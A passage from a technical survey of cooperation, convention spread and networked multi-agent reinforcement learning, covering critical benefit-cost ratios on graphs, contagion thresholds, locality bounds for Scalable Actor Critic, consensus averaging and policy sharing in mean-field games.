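| Degree | 20 agents | 100 agents | Very large population |
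|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.04 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.26 | 4 |
| 8 | 36 | 9.33 | 8 |

With b/c = 5, copying favours cooperation at degree 2 in all three populations, at degree 4 only with more than 32 agents, and never at degree 8. No ratio is high enough if N is 2k or less. Adding agents at a fixed degree helps cooperation because, in a small population, the benefits an agent creates soon reach its competitors too. According to *Fixation probabilities for any configuration of two strategies on regular graphs* (2016), the critical ratio does not depend on the initial number of cooperators, as long as they are in random positions.

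Even above the critical ratio, a lone cooperator in a population of 100 takes over only slightly more than 1 per cent of the time. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) adds that a graph with a lower critical ratio is not always better for the emergence of cooperation.

On irregular graphs, the critical ratio can be very different from the average degree. On a star, a random walk alternates between the hub and the outer agents, so t₃ equals t₁ and no ratio is high enough for cooperation to spread. Linking the hubs of two large stars lowers the critical ratio to 2.5. Linking the hubs of many such stars to one another lowers it to 1.5, below the average degree of 2.

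Allen and colleagues also computed the critical ratio for 1.3 million random graphs of 100 to 150 agents. It was positive for 71 per cent of them, and in all of these it exceeded the average degree. The remaining graphs cannot support cooperation in this game. Cooperation became harder and eventually impossible as average degree rose, but the difficulty varied widely among graphs with the same average degree.

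Strong ties between pairs of agents help cooperation most. Suppose each agent in a large population has nine neighbours. If all links count equally, the critical ratio b/c is 9. If one link per agent counts eight times as much as each of the others, both for payoffs and for copying, the critical ratio falls to 3.6, so b/c = 5 is enough for cooperation to spread without removing any links. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, call the number of equally weighted neighbours that would give the same critical ratio the effective degree.

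### Hubs

Results for weak selection leave out the best-known effect of irregular graphs. In *Scale-free networks provide a unifying framework for the emergence of cooperation* (2005), Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco found that hubs can greatly help cooperation. Their result is for strong selection, where the payoff from the game determines fitness, as *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* summarises it.

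A cooperating hub with 40 neighbours, half of whom cooperate, earns 20 × 5 − 40 = 60, while a defector with four neighbours can earn at most 20. The hub's neighbours therefore copy it, which raises its payoff further. A defecting hub would earn 100 at first, but its payoff would collapse as its neighbours copied it. The hub's influence also makes the network fragile. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* mentions large drops in cooperation after an experimenter switched one influential agent to defection.

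The hub's advantage depends on summing payoffs. Averaged over its neighbours, the cooperating hub's payoff is 1.5, while a defector with two cooperators among its four neighbours averages 2.5. The hub is then no longer the agent to copy, and according to the review, its effect weakens when agents compare payoffs normalised in this way. A designer's choice between summed and averaged rewards therefore affects how much hubs matter, just as it affects the stability thresholds in the previous section.

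### How conventions spread

In the main theorems on coordination, agents play best responses instead of copying. Each agent knows its own payoff table, observes its neighbours' actions and chooses the action with the highest payoff against them. In the timing game of the first section, the local timing is the safer convention, since a traffic light gets a higher payoff from the better joint timing only if more than two thirds of its neighbours use it.

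*Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (Ellison, 1993) analyses how long agents who occasionally make mistakes take to reach the safer convention, which here is the local timing. Suppose 100 lights all use the joint timing, each updates every round, and each picks the wrong timing 5 per cent of the time. If every light depends on all the others, about a third of them must err at once before switching is worthwhile for any light, and the probability of that is about one in 10¹⁸ per round. On a ring, where each light depends only on its two neighbours, two adjacent mistakes are enough, and they occur in roughly one round in five. Each of the two lights then has one neighbour on the local timing, which is enough to keep it there, and the lights on either side switch for the same reason. The local timing spreads by about one light in each direction per round and covers the ring in about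 fifty rounds.

*Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) shows how the expected wait depends on population size in general. When all N agents interact with each other and the error probability ε is small, the wait for these payoffs grows like ε^(−(N−1)/3), which is exponential in N. On a ring where each agent interacts with its k nearest neighbours on either side, the wait is at most of order ε^(−k), whatever the population size. Ellison concluded that history largely determines play in large, fully mixed populations, while evolutionary forces can plausibly determine it when interaction is local. Local interaction is harmful in the traffic-light example because it leads to the worse convention sooner. In several of the models that Weidenholzer surveys, the better convention can win if agents copy the most successful behaviour they see instead of playing best responses.

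In *Contagion*, Morris (2000) removed the mistakes and asked whether a convention can spread from a finite group to an infinite population by best responses alone. If agents adopt the convention once a proportion q of their neighbours have, it can spread only when q is below a contagion threshold that depends on the graph. The threshold is 1/2 on a line, 1/4 on a square grid with four neighbours and 3/8 when diagonal neighbours count as well. For the local timing q is 1/3, so it can spread on a line but not on the four-neighbour grid, where a light next to a straight front of adopters has only one adopter among its four neighbours. Adding the diagonals gives that light three adopters among eight neighbours, which is enough, so doubling the degree makes it easier for a convention to spread on the grid.

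Morris also proved that no graph has a threshold above 1/2. An agent that joins when more than half its neighbours are already adopters removes more links from the group's boundary than it adds. A finite group starts with finitely many boundary links, so the process must stop. The joint timing needs a threshold of two thirds, so it cannot spread this way on any graph. A convention stops spreading at a cohesive group, one whose members have most of their neighbours inside it. On the four-neighbour grid, such groups allow the two timings to coexist indefinitely, with a coordination failure at every border between them. This result depends on starting from a finite group. Morris cites work suggesting that the safer convention would take over the same grid if even a small share of agents, scattered at random, began with it.

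Montanari and Saberi (2008) proved in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models* that degree alone cannot determine the speed when agents rarely err. The waiting time grows exponentially with the height of a barrier. For any group of adopters, the barrier is the number of links leaving the group minus a bonus for each member. With the timing game's payoffs, the bonus is a third of the degree, or 4/3 on a graph of degree 4. On a grid, a three-by-three block of adopters has 12 outgoing links and a total bonus of 12, so its barrier is zero, and larger blocks grow easily. In a random graph of degree 4, nearby agents share few neighbours, and a connected group of s agents typically has about 2s + 2 outgoing links. Its barrier is therefore about 2s/3 + 2, which keeps rising until the group is a sizeable part of the network. As a result, the waiting time is bounded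 on the grid but exponential in the number of agents on the random graph, although both have degree 4. Small-world networks with enough long-range shortcuts are slow for the same reason as the random graph.

Frequent mistakes can remove this difference. In *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, Kreindler and Young (2012) studied agents that choose by the softmax rule and start on the old convention. If the agents err at least 5 per cent of the time at the start and the new convention's advantage exceeds 83 per cent, the expected time until half of them have switched has a single bound for all regular graphs, whatever their size. If the advantage is at least 150 per cent, that time is under 80 rounds of revision on any network. By their measure, the local timing has an advantage of 100 per cent, because a light that switches alone loses 2 when everyone uses the local timing and 1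 when everyone uses the joint timing. The same lights on the same random graph can therefore keep the better timing for an exponentially long time if they seldom err, but lose it quickly if they err often.

The slow spread on well-connected graphs also depends on agents choosing between separate conventions. When they can instead choose any value on a continuous scale, best responses converge faster on a complete graph than on a ring, according to *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2012).

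### What changes without copying

Copying requires agents to share their strategies and payoffs. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes this as often neither feasible nor realistic. A reinforcement learner sees only its own reward, and for it the derivation of b/c > k fails at two steps. First, the cooperator has one extra cooperating neighbour because copying spreads strategies along links, and without copying nothing makes neighbours alike. Second, a copier compares two agents with different neighbours, whereas a memoryless learner compares its own two actions against the same neighbours, so cooperating lowers its payoff by ck.

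Allen and colleagues' formula traces the ancestry of copied strategies, so it fails along with the first step. The argument about hubs fails because a cooperating hub's neighbours cannot see its high income, and the hub saves the most by defecting.

The copying models also use one graph for both interaction and information, so an agent helps the same neighbours whose strategies it may copy. If agents copied strangers instead, cooperators would have no more cooperating partners than defectors would. The rule therefore does not cover cases where a designer adds an interaction link without an information link, or the reverse.

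The coordination theorems carry over better to learning agents, because best responses require no knowledge of neighbours' payoffs and a learner can estimate from its own rewards which action is better. The waiting times in these theorems do not carry over directly, though. Ellison's ring changes convention because lights respond at once to two mistakes. Q-learners adjust their estimates gradually, so the mistaken lights will usually have switched back before their neighbours change actions.

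Learners that remember or observe others' actions can also cooperate through reciprocity. Zheng and colleagues describe pairs of Q-learners that sustain cooperation by repeating an action that went well and switching after one that went badly. This happens when the learners give enough weight to past experience and future rewards. On a lattice, Q-learners that observe their neighbours start contributing to a shared pot at substantially lower returns than agents that copy others. One study in the review found that the lattice helps learners cooperate only when the neighbourhood they interact in overlaps with the one they learn in.

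Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of degree directly in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*. They placed 2,500 Q-learners on a square lattice and gave each between 1 and 12 neighbours. Each learner observed how many of its neighbours had cooperated, chose to cooperate or defect with an exploration rate of 1 per cent, and received the average payoff over its neighbours. The payoffs correspond to a benefit of 1.1 and a cost of 0.1. At this ratio of 11, the copying rule would favour cooperation on a regular graph of the same size at every degree from 2 to 10.

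Cooperation among the learners was highest with three neighbours and declined with more. With one neighbour, agents cooperated only through random exploration. With twelve neighbours, they cooperated for a single round at a time and switched actions in 14 per cent of rounds. On preferential-attachment graphs, agents with four neighbours cooperated most and hubs hardly cooperated at all, which is the reverse of what happens when agents copy each other.

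Ku and colleagues argue that the peak arises because agents with few neighbours have too little information to detect chances for reciprocity, while agents with many have too much to form a stable policy. But the number of neighbours also sets how many agents affect the learner's reward. With averaged payoffs, a switch by one of k neighbours changes that reward by 1.1/k, so each neighbour has less power to reward or punish as k grows. This could produce the decline without any overload of information. The rise from one neighbour to three may also be partly due to how neighbours are chosen. Each agent draws its neighbours at random from the four nearest, so if the draws are independent, an agent with one neighbour has only a one-in-four chance that the neighbour responds to it in return. Separating these explanations would require varying how many neighbours an agent observes while keeping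 fixed how many affect its reward.

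## Theorems on how far each agent must look

How many agents a learner should observe is a separate question from how many affect its reward. One body of theory isolates the first question by fixing the interaction graph and varying how far along it each agent looks. Observing every agent is impossible in a large system. If each light in the five-by-five traffic grid distinguishes ten traffic conditions and chooses among its five phases, a Q-table for the whole grid needs 50²⁵ entries, about 3 × 10⁴², and each extra light multiplies that number by fifty.

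### Influence travels one link per step

The theory uses a networked Markov decision process, in which each agent has its own state, action and reward. An agent's next state depends only on its own action and on the current states of itself and its neighbours, though the theory works the same way when neighbours' actions also matter. The agents try to maximise the average of everyone's discounted rewards, but each chooses its actions based only on its own state. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (Qu, Wierman and Li, 2019) gives a traffic example in which each agent is a road, its state is the number of cars waiting to make each turn, and its reward is minus the length of its queues.

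Take an agent i and change the states and actions of all agents more than κ links away. After one step, the change can have reached agents κ links away, and after two steps, agents κ − 1 links away. It cannot affect agent i before step κ + 1, when discounting has reduced the weight of a reward to γ^(κ+1). If rewards lie between 0 and r̄, all the rewards from then on are together worth at most r̄γ^(κ+1)/(1 − γ). Hence

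|Q_i(near, far) − Q_i(near, far′)| ≤ c ρ^(κ+1), with c = r̄/(1 − γ) and ρ = γ,

where "near" stands for the states and actions within κ links, and "far" and "far′" for any two settings of the rest. This is the exponential decay property. If each agent's state also forgets its starting point at a rate μ per step, ρ falls to γμ.

An agent can therefore use a truncated Q-function, which has entries only for the states and actions of agents within κ links and averages over those of all other agents. The error is at most cρ^(κ+1), whatever weights the average uses.

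Suppose rewards go up to 1 and γ is 0.9, so no value exceeds 10. Looking 20 links away leaves an error of at most 10 × 0.9²¹, or about 1.09. The number of agents within that radius depends on the graph:

| Radius κ | Error bound | Agents on a ring | Agents on a square grid | Agents on a random graph of degree 4, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 5 | 13 | 17 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 11 | 61 | 485 |
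| 10 | 3.1 | 21 | 221 | 118,097 |
| 20 | 1.09 | 41 | 841 | 7 × 10⁹ |

The size of the network only sets an upper limit on these numbers. On a ring of a million agents, each agent still has to consider only 41. On a star, every agent is within two links of all the others, and the hub is within one. Each agent must therefore consider the whole network, however large it grows. Degree alone does not determine how many agents each must consider either, since the grid and the random graph both have degree 4 but their numbers differ.

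The bound also requires tables too large to store. With only two states and two actions per agent, a table covering the 41 agents on the ring needs 4⁴¹ entries, about 5 × 10²⁴. A radius of 2 needs only 1,024 entries, but then the theorem guarantees only that the error is at most 7.3 on a scale of 10. The theorem is therefore much more useful for explaining how table size grows with the graph than for certifying a radius small enough to use in practice.

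### Scalable Actor Critic

In Qu, Wierman and Li's algorithm, Scalable Actor Critic, a critic estimates truncated Q-values and an actor adjusts the policy. The algorithm repeats four steps.

1. All agents keep their policies fixed for an episode. Each starts a table with a zero for every combination of states and actions within κ links.
2. After every step, agent i moves the entry for the combination that has just occurred towards its own reward plus γ times the entry for the combination that followed. This is the Q-learning update without the maximum, so the table estimates the value of the current policies.
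3. At the end of the episode, agent i collects the table values of all agents within κ links and adds them up for each step. It uses the sums to estimate how a small change in its policy would change the total reward. Leaving out more distant agents costs little, because agent i's actions barely affect their values.
4. Agent i adjusts its policy slightly in the direction that raises the estimated total, and a new episode begins.

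The agents exchange information only during training. With κ = 0 they exchange nothing, and the algorithm reduces to independent learning.

The radius κ sets both how much of the system an agent's critic takes into account and, in step 3, whose rewards the agent tries to raise. The second role matters a great deal in Qu and colleagues' first test, in which eight agents form a line and γ is 0.7. Only the first agent ever receives a reward, which depends on the state of the second agent one step earlier. Performance improved with κ, but most of the gain came when κ rose from 0 to 1. At κ = 0 no agent can learn anything useful, because seven never receive a reward and the first cannot influence its own. At κ = 1 the second agent counts the first agent's reward, and by choosing the right action it can secure that reward at least 80 per cent of the time.

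The other test had 36 wireless users on a six-by-six grid. A transmission fails if neighbours send to the same access point at once. κ = 1 again beat independent learning, and κ = 2 added little. A user with κ = 1 takes its neighbours' queues into account and values their successful transmissions, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from better information and how much from a more cooperative objective.

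Maximising the total payoff removes much of the difficulty of cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma of the first section, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 0.1 and raises its partner's by 0.5, so an agent that maximises the total always cooperates. In the two-light timing game, a light that counts both payoffs adopts the joint timing once its partner uses it with probability above one sixth, rather than the two thirds required when it counts only its own payoff, so lights that start at random will settle on the better convention. The theorems therefore apply to a traffic authority that can program all its lights to serve the city, but not to firms or drivers who each learn to maximise their own payoffs.

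Scalable Actor Critic is guaranteed to reduce the average squared gradient of the total reward to a floor proportional to ρ^(κ+1) as training continues. The gradient measures how fast the total reward would change with small changes in the policies. The number of training steps need not grow exponentially with the number of agents, but it does grow with the number of combinations of states and actions in the largest neighbourhood. In a complete graph, that neighbourhood includes every agent once κ is 1.

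The constant in front of ρ^(κ+1) is large. In the worked example, the floor exceeds the paper's upper limit on the squared gradient until κ reaches 67. On a square grid, a neighbourhood of that radius contains 9,113 agents.

### Strong and weak influence

The discount-only bound assumes the worst case, in which a distant change arrives undiminished and then alters every later reward from zero to the maximum. Discounting alone also works badly when later rewards matter. With five-second steps, as in the traffic grid, γ = 0.9 halves the weight of a reward in about 33 seconds, which is too short a horizon for most congestion. With γ = 0.99 the weight takes nearly six minutes to halve, but ρ^κ then falls below 1 per cent only after about 458 links.

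Without discounting, an agent's influence need not fade with distance. Qu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward*, showed that maximising the long-run average reward can encode graph colouring and other problems for which no efficient general method is known. They also found a condition that rules such cases out. Let C_ij be the largest change in the probabilities of agent i's next state that a change in agent j's current state can cause, on a scale from 0 to 1. For j = i, it also covers changes in agent i's own action. If the values of C_ij for each agent i add up to at most ρ < 1, exponential decay holds with that ρ.

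Suppose an agent's influence on itself is 0.3 and each neighbour's influence on it is 0.1. The total influence on an agent is then 0.5 on a ring and 0.7 on a four-neighbour grid, regardless of the number of agents. The total is 1.2 for the hub of a ten-agent star and for every agent in a complete graph of ten, so the condition fails on both networks. As with the stability thresholds for Q-learning, extra neighbours do harm only if they add to the total influence.

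*A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL* (Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sum for each agent with the spectral radius of the whole matrix of influences. With the same illustrative numbers, the spectral radius is 0.6 for the ten-agent star, which now passes, and 1.2 for the complete graph, which still fails. Passing saves little on a star, because the hub has to look at everyone anyway. Weak coupling combined with discounting shortens the distance each agent must look. With γ = 0.99 and a spectral radius of 0.5, about 7 links are enough instead of 458.

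Their matrix also accounts for how strongly the agents' policies react to what they observe. Suppose agent 2's next state copies agent 1's action. If agent 1 acts almost the same way in every state, a change in agent 1's state hardly affects agent 2. For softmax policies, the reaction is at most L/(2T), where T is the exploration rate and L is the most that a change in one agent's state can shift the scores that softmax converts into probabilities. Exploration therefore keeps influence local and helps learning settle, but again leads to worse choices. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that policies improve under local truncation, but the proof assumes access to quantities that agents generally cannot compute from local information.

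### Seeing further spreads influence further

If light k reacts to what it observes at light i, and k's action affects light j, then i influences j within one step, even if no road joins i and j. A communication link that agents use while acting can therefore create a new interaction link. For a given set of policies, the communication links in Scalable Actor Critic do not create new interaction links, because agents use them only for training and act on their own states.

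*Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) works out how much more slowly influence decays with distance when each policy observes agents up to κ_π links away. Influence can then travel κ_π + 1 links per step, so the base of the decay, ρ, rises from γ to γ^(1/(κ_π+1)). In the worked example, letting each agent see its immediate neighbours raises the base from 0.9 to 0.95. To keep the factor ρ^(κ+1) as small as before, the critic's radius has to grow from 20 links to 41, where it covers 83 agents on a ring and 3,445 on a grid. *Distributed primal-dual algorithm for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning under coupled policies* (2025) also finds that outside influence reaches agents faster under such policies. The extra information may still help agents act better, but it makes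 the consequences of their actions harder to estimate.

Wang and colleagues also keep a separate error term for the distant rewards that an agent leaves out when it adjusts its policy. Each omitted effect may be tiny, but many of them can add up. On a grid, 4d agents lie at distance d, so with ρ = 0.9 their combined effect is at most proportional to 4d × 0.9^d, which shrinks towards zero as d grows. On a random graph of degree 4, the number of agents at distance d roughly triples with each additional link, which outpaces the decay until the whole network is within reach.

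### Larger state spaces and new environments

Tables also fail when states are continuous, such as room temperatures. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs*, replaced the table with a list of numerical features. They write the probability of moving from the current situation to the next as a sum of products, with one factor depending only on the current situation and the other only on the next. The expected future value is then a weighted sum of the first factors, so the critic needs to learn only the weights. The number of features depends on the size of the largest neighbourhood, not the whole network.

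In a simulated building with 50 heating zones, the method approached the cost of the optimal controller as the agents observed more of their surroundings. It also achieved a higher reward than a standard neural-network critic at synchronising 20 oscillators. Both networks were connected and every agent had two neighbours, so both were rings, which are the easiest case for truncation.

If each critic has a fixed number of features, increasing its radius can lower the reward. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, simulated between 8 and 64 machines that need maintenance and affect their neighbours' condition. On a line with 16 features per critic, the average reward per machine was 0.68 at a radius of 1 but 0.39 at a radius of 3. The larger radius did as well as the smaller one with 32 features on a line and 64 on a grid. A larger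 radius improved the estimate in principle, but the critic had to represent more agents with the same number of features. The averages pool networks of different sizes, so they do not isolate the effect of size.

Liang, Shi and colleagues (2025) reduced the critic's input in *Causality Meets Locality* by first learning which of the neighbours' variables matter. Their agents train in several environments, then adapt to a new one by estimating its hidden parameters from a few runs. The bound on the value error is three times the ordinary truncation bound, or 3.3 in the worked example at 20 links. The training guarantee also has error terms that shrink as the number of training environments and the data used to identify each one increase. The guarantee assumes that the same variables affect each other in every environment, so it covers changes in traffic on the same roads but not a different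 road map.

### Stuck at a stationary point

A gradient of zero means only that small changes bring no immediate improvement. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with two agents that both receive 2 if they choose action a, 1 if they choose b and 0 if they differ. If each chooses a with probability below one third, any small increase in that probability lowers the expected reward, so both learn to choose b. A central learner would still reach a, because it can shift probability directly from "both b" to "both a". Agents that start at even odds also learn to choose a, so the problem mainly affects systems whose agents have already settled on a convention.

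In their other example, an agent cannot see the state it controls. It would earn a reward at nearly every step if it always chose left or always chose right, but only at two thirds of steps if it chose at random. Yet the gradient is zero when the agent chooses left and right with equal probability, because the benefit of choosing left more often in some hidden states cancels the harm in others. This objection is weaker in practice, since any slight imbalance would push the agent away from equal probabilities.

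A large enough bonus for randomness removes such traps. In the two-action game, the objective has a single peak once the weight on the bonus exceeds 0.75, and just above that weight both agents choose action a about 91 per cent of the time. *Global Convergence of Localized Policy Iteration in Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2022) proved that agents using only local information can come close to the best joint policy when the objective includes such a bonus. The remaining gap shrinks polynomially with κ, more slowly than the truncation error, which shrinks exponentially.

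## Sharing estimates and policies with neighbours

Scalable Actor Critic leaves out everything beyond a fixed number of links. Agents that exchange messages repeatedly can learn about the whole network from their neighbours alone, because each message can include what its sender received in earlier rounds. The number of rounds this takes depends on the communication graph and on whether the agents average what they receive or select the best of it.

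### Averaging and the spectral gap

Suppose every traffic light in a city needs to know the average queue per junction. Light i starts with its own queue as its estimate, x_i. In every round it replaces the estimate by a weighted mean of its own and its neighbours':

x_i ← Σ_j w_ij x_j

Each light's weights add up to 1, and two lights give each other the same weight, so in any exchange one estimate rises by as much as the other falls. The average of all the estimates therefore stays the same. For example, ten lights might form a ring, with each giving a weight of one third to itself and to each of its two neighbours. If one light has a queue of 90 and the others have none, three lights estimate 30 after one round. After two rounds, five lights in a row estimate 10, 20, 30, 20 and 10. All ten estimates eventually approach 9, the average.

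The spectral gap g is one minus the second-largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of the matrix of weights. The largest eigenvalue is 1 and belongs to full agreement, which averaging leaves alone. The second-largest belongs to the pattern of disagreement that fades most slowly. On a ring this is a gentle wave, with high estimates on one side and low ones on the other. Each light's neighbours then hold almost the same estimate as the light itself, so averaging with them changes little. Disagreement shrinks at least by the factor 1 − g in every round, so to cut it by a factor F the agents need at most

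t = ln F / −ln(1 − g)

rounds, which is close to (ln F)/g when the gap is small.

On a ring of N agents with weights of one third, the second eigenvalue is ⅓ + ⅔ cos(2π/N). With 10 agents it is 0.873, and reducing disagreement by a factor of 100 takes 34 rounds. With 100 agents it is 0.9987, and the same reduction takes about 3,500 rounds. On a complete graph with equal weights, every agent has the exact average after one round. The table extends the calculation to other graphs using Metropolis weights, a common rule that gives each link a weight of 1/(1 + the larger of its two agents' degrees). This rule reproduces the weights used above.

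| Communication graph | Agents | Spectral gap | Rounds of averaging | Diameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 10 | 0.127 | 34 | 5 |
| Ring | 100 | 0.0013 | 3,500 | 50 |
| Star | 10 | 0.1 | 44 | 2 |
| Star | 100 | 0.01 | 460 | 2 |
| Square grid, opposite edges joined | 100 | 0.076 | 58 | 10 |
| Complete | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

According to *Distributed and Stochastic Optimization Methods with Gradient Compression and Local Steps* (2021), the inverse of the spectral gap generally grows with the square of the number of agents on a ring and in proportion to the number of agents on a two-dimensional grid, but stays constant on a complete graph. Agents on a star are slow to agree despite the short paths between them, because the hub has to divide its averaging weight among all of them and each outer agent keeps most of its old estimate.

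The last column shows how many rounds one item, such as the highest number any agent holds, takes to reach every agent. On the ring of 100 agents, this takes 50 rounds, while getting a good average takes 3,500.

Denser graphs need fewer rounds but more messages per round. *Communication-Efficient Topologies for Decentralized Learning with O(1) Consensus Rate* (2022) aims to improve this trade-off. Chow, Shi and colleagues (2016), in *Expander Graph and Communication-Efficient Decentralized Optimization*, identified expander graphs, which have few links but no bottlenecks, as near-optimal choices. A large random graph in which every agent has four neighbours is typically an expander. Its gap is close to 0.107 however many agents it has, so about 41 rounds are enough. With 10,000 agents, that means 820,000 exchanges (41 rounds over 20,000 links), compared with 50 million for a complete graph,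 which needs only one round. The grid also has 20,000 links but would need about 5,800 rounds.

This random graph is useful for averaging because the number of agents within reach grows rapidly, although the same growth was a disadvantage when the graph served as an interaction graph.

### The networked actor-critic

In Zhang and colleagues' 2018 algorithm, agents use averaging to maximise the team's average reward. Every agent observes the full state and everyone's actions but keeps its own reward and policy private. At each step, agent i does the following.

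1. It receives its reward r_i and updates μ_i, a running average of its own rewards.
2. It chooses its next action from its own policy and observes what the others chose.
3. Its critic computes the error δ_i = r_i − μ_i + Q_i(s′, a′) − Q_i(s, a), where a and a′ are the actions of all agents together, and adjusts its parameters to reduce the error.
4. Its actor compares the Q-value of what just happened with the average Q-value over agent i's own possible actions, with the other agents' actions held fixed. If the comparison is favourable, the actor makes the chosen action more likely.
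5. It sends the critic's parameters to its neighbours and replaces them with a weighted mean of its own and theirs.

Only the last step uses the communication graph. Without that step, each critic would learn to predict its own agent's rewards. When the step is included and the critics are linear (weighted sums of fixed features), the mean of their parameters changes exactly as a single critic's parameters would if it received the team's average reward. The learning steps shrink over time, so averaging eventually reduces the differences between critics faster than learning creates them, and every agent ends up with nearly the same critic. Zhang and colleagues also proved that an agent can work out how its own policy affects the team's reward using only that policy and the team's Q-function, without knowing the other agents' policies.

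Their convergence proof covers linear critics paired with actors that learn more slowly. They also tested neural networks in simulation, but have no convergence guarantee for them. As before, convergence means only that the agents reach a stationary point, which can be the worse of two conventions.

The requirement that every agent observe everything is harder to meet than the need for a communication network. In a city with 100 junctions, each traffic light would need the queues and phases at all 100, although it exchanges data only with its neighbours. The memory required is modest, because the critic has a fixed number of parameters and the list of actions grows only in proportion to the number of agents.

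Averaging critics changes an agent's objective as well as its information. The agents then maximise the team's reward, as in Scalable Actor Critic, and have no reason to defect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents with fully averaged critics will therefore learn to cooperate, whereas the same agents without a link learn to defect. An agent maximising only its own reward would do better to keep its own critic. This limits the usefulness of critic sharing between rival firms, even though *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* extends it to adversarial and mixed settings.

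### Agents that see only their surroundings

In *Networked Agents in the Dark*, Varela, Sardinha and Melo (2025) dropped the assumption that every agent observes everything. If each agent has only its own observation, two critics with identical parameters can give different values for the same situation, so averaging the parameters no longer produces a value for the team.

Their agents average the learning targets instead. After each episode, agent i computes a target y_i = r_i + γV_i(o_i′) for every step, where r_i is its reward, o_i′ is its next observation and V_i is its critic's estimate of the discounted reward from there on. The agents average these targets over K rounds, on a network whose links change at random between rounds, and each agent trains its critic and actor on the result. From time to time they also average their critic and actor parameters. With K = 0 and no parameter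 averaging, they are independent learners. The agents communicate only during training.

The tests used teams of two to four learners. In the hardest foraging task, three agents collect five fruits on a 15-by-15 grid and can pick up some of them only by working together. In the game of tag, three predators chase a faster prey, and only the predator that catches it receives a reward. The table gives average returns.

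| Method | Foraging, hard version | Tag |
|---|---|---|
| Central critic | 0.53 | 26.6 |
| Averaged targets, critics and actors | 0.52 | 26.1 |
| Averaged critics only | 0.41 | 19.6 |
| Independent learners | 0.45 | 19.1 |

Averaging only the critics, as Zhang and colleagues had proposed, did no better than learning independently. Most of the improvement in tag came from adding the averaged targets. Averaging also gives every predator credit for a third of each catch, so the gain comes from both better information and a more cooperative objective, as in the tests of Scalable Actor Critic.

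The benefit was much less clear when Varela and colleagues applied the same idea to Q-learning. In tag, the networked Q-learners scored 15.8 and the independent ones 15.5, while a central method scored 23.3. In two other games, the independent learners averaged slightly higher than the networked ones. No test varied the shape of the graph, and with so few agents, a few rounds of averaging would bring agreement on almost any connected graph.

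### Copying better-rated policies

Averaging works better for estimates than for policies. If half the agents have learned to meet in the north corner and half in the south, the mean of their policies may lead them to neither corner. In *Networked Communication for Decentralised Agents in Mean-Field Games*, Benjamin and Abate (2023) let agents adopt a neighbour's entire policy rather than average the two.

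A mean-field game models a very large population of identical agents. An agent's reward and next state depend only on its own state and action and on the share of agents in each state. In equilibrium, every agent follows a policy that is a best response to the distribution that policy produces. The theory assumes infinitely many agents. If N agents use the equilibrium policy, each can still gain by deviating, but by an amount at most of order 1/√N.

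The error shrinks with the square root of the number of agents because it comes from random variation. If each agent is in a certain place with probability one half, independently of the others, the share of agents there typically differs from one half by 10 percentage points in a population of 25, by 3 in one of 250 and by 1 in one of 2,500. More agents therefore improve the approximation, but halving the error takes four times as many. The stability thresholds for complete graphs rose with the number of agents because payoffs added up over neighbours, whereas in a mean-field game each agent's share of the distribution shrinks as the population grows.

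Benjamin and Abate's agents learn during a single continuous run without resets. In each iteration, an agent estimates Q-values from its own experience and updates its policy. It then follows the new policy for 100 steps and records the discounted reward as the policy's rating, σ. It broadcasts the policy and rating to all agents within a certain radius. It then chooses among its own policy and those it has received, adopting policy j with probability proportional to e^(σ_j/τ). If it has two policies to choose from, rated 6 and 5, and τ = 1, it adopts the better-rated one 73 per cent of the time. This method adds the payoff-based copying used in evolutionary models to reinforcement learning.

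The theorem covers a simpler version of this scheme, in which the ratings are unrelated to the policies' quality. Copying still helps, because agents disturb each other's Q-value estimates less when they follow fewer different policies. The bound on an agent's expected distance from equilibrium then lies between the bound for central learning, where one agent's policy goes to everyone, and the bound for independent learning. If the network is fixed and connected, with diameter d, and agents always adopt the highest-rated policy they receive, roughly (1 − 1/d)^C of the gap between those two bounds remains after C rounds of communication, and none remains once C reaches d. One round leaves about 80 per cent of the gap on a ring of 10 agents, 98 per cent on a ring of 100 and none on a complete graph.

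The theorem requires such small learning steps and so many samples that none of the three methods learns in practical time. In the experiments, the agents reuse stored experience and rate policies by their actual returns, so the theorem's guarantee no longer applies. With these changes, networked learning can outperform central learning, though the theorem's ordering of the bounds gave no reason to expect this.

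In most of the experiments, 250 agents moved around an eight-by-eight grid. They played a gathering game, in which their reward rose with the share of the population in the same cell, and a corner game, in which they had to agree on one of four corners to meet in. Agents communicated in a single round per iteration, with broadcast radii from 0.2 to 1 times the grid's diagonal. Independent learners hardly improved in the gathering game, while networked agents with any radius above 0.2 matched central learning and at times beat it. In the corner game, networked agents had clearly higher returns than independent ones at every radius. But on a larger 16-by-16 grid, only the radii of 0.8 and 1 helped in the corner game.

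The game stayed the same while the radius varied, so these comparisons come close to isolating the effect of the communication graph. However, agents that succeed in gathering in one place also come within range of each other, which makes the graph denser. It is therefore hard to tell how much of their later progress depends on the radius that was set.

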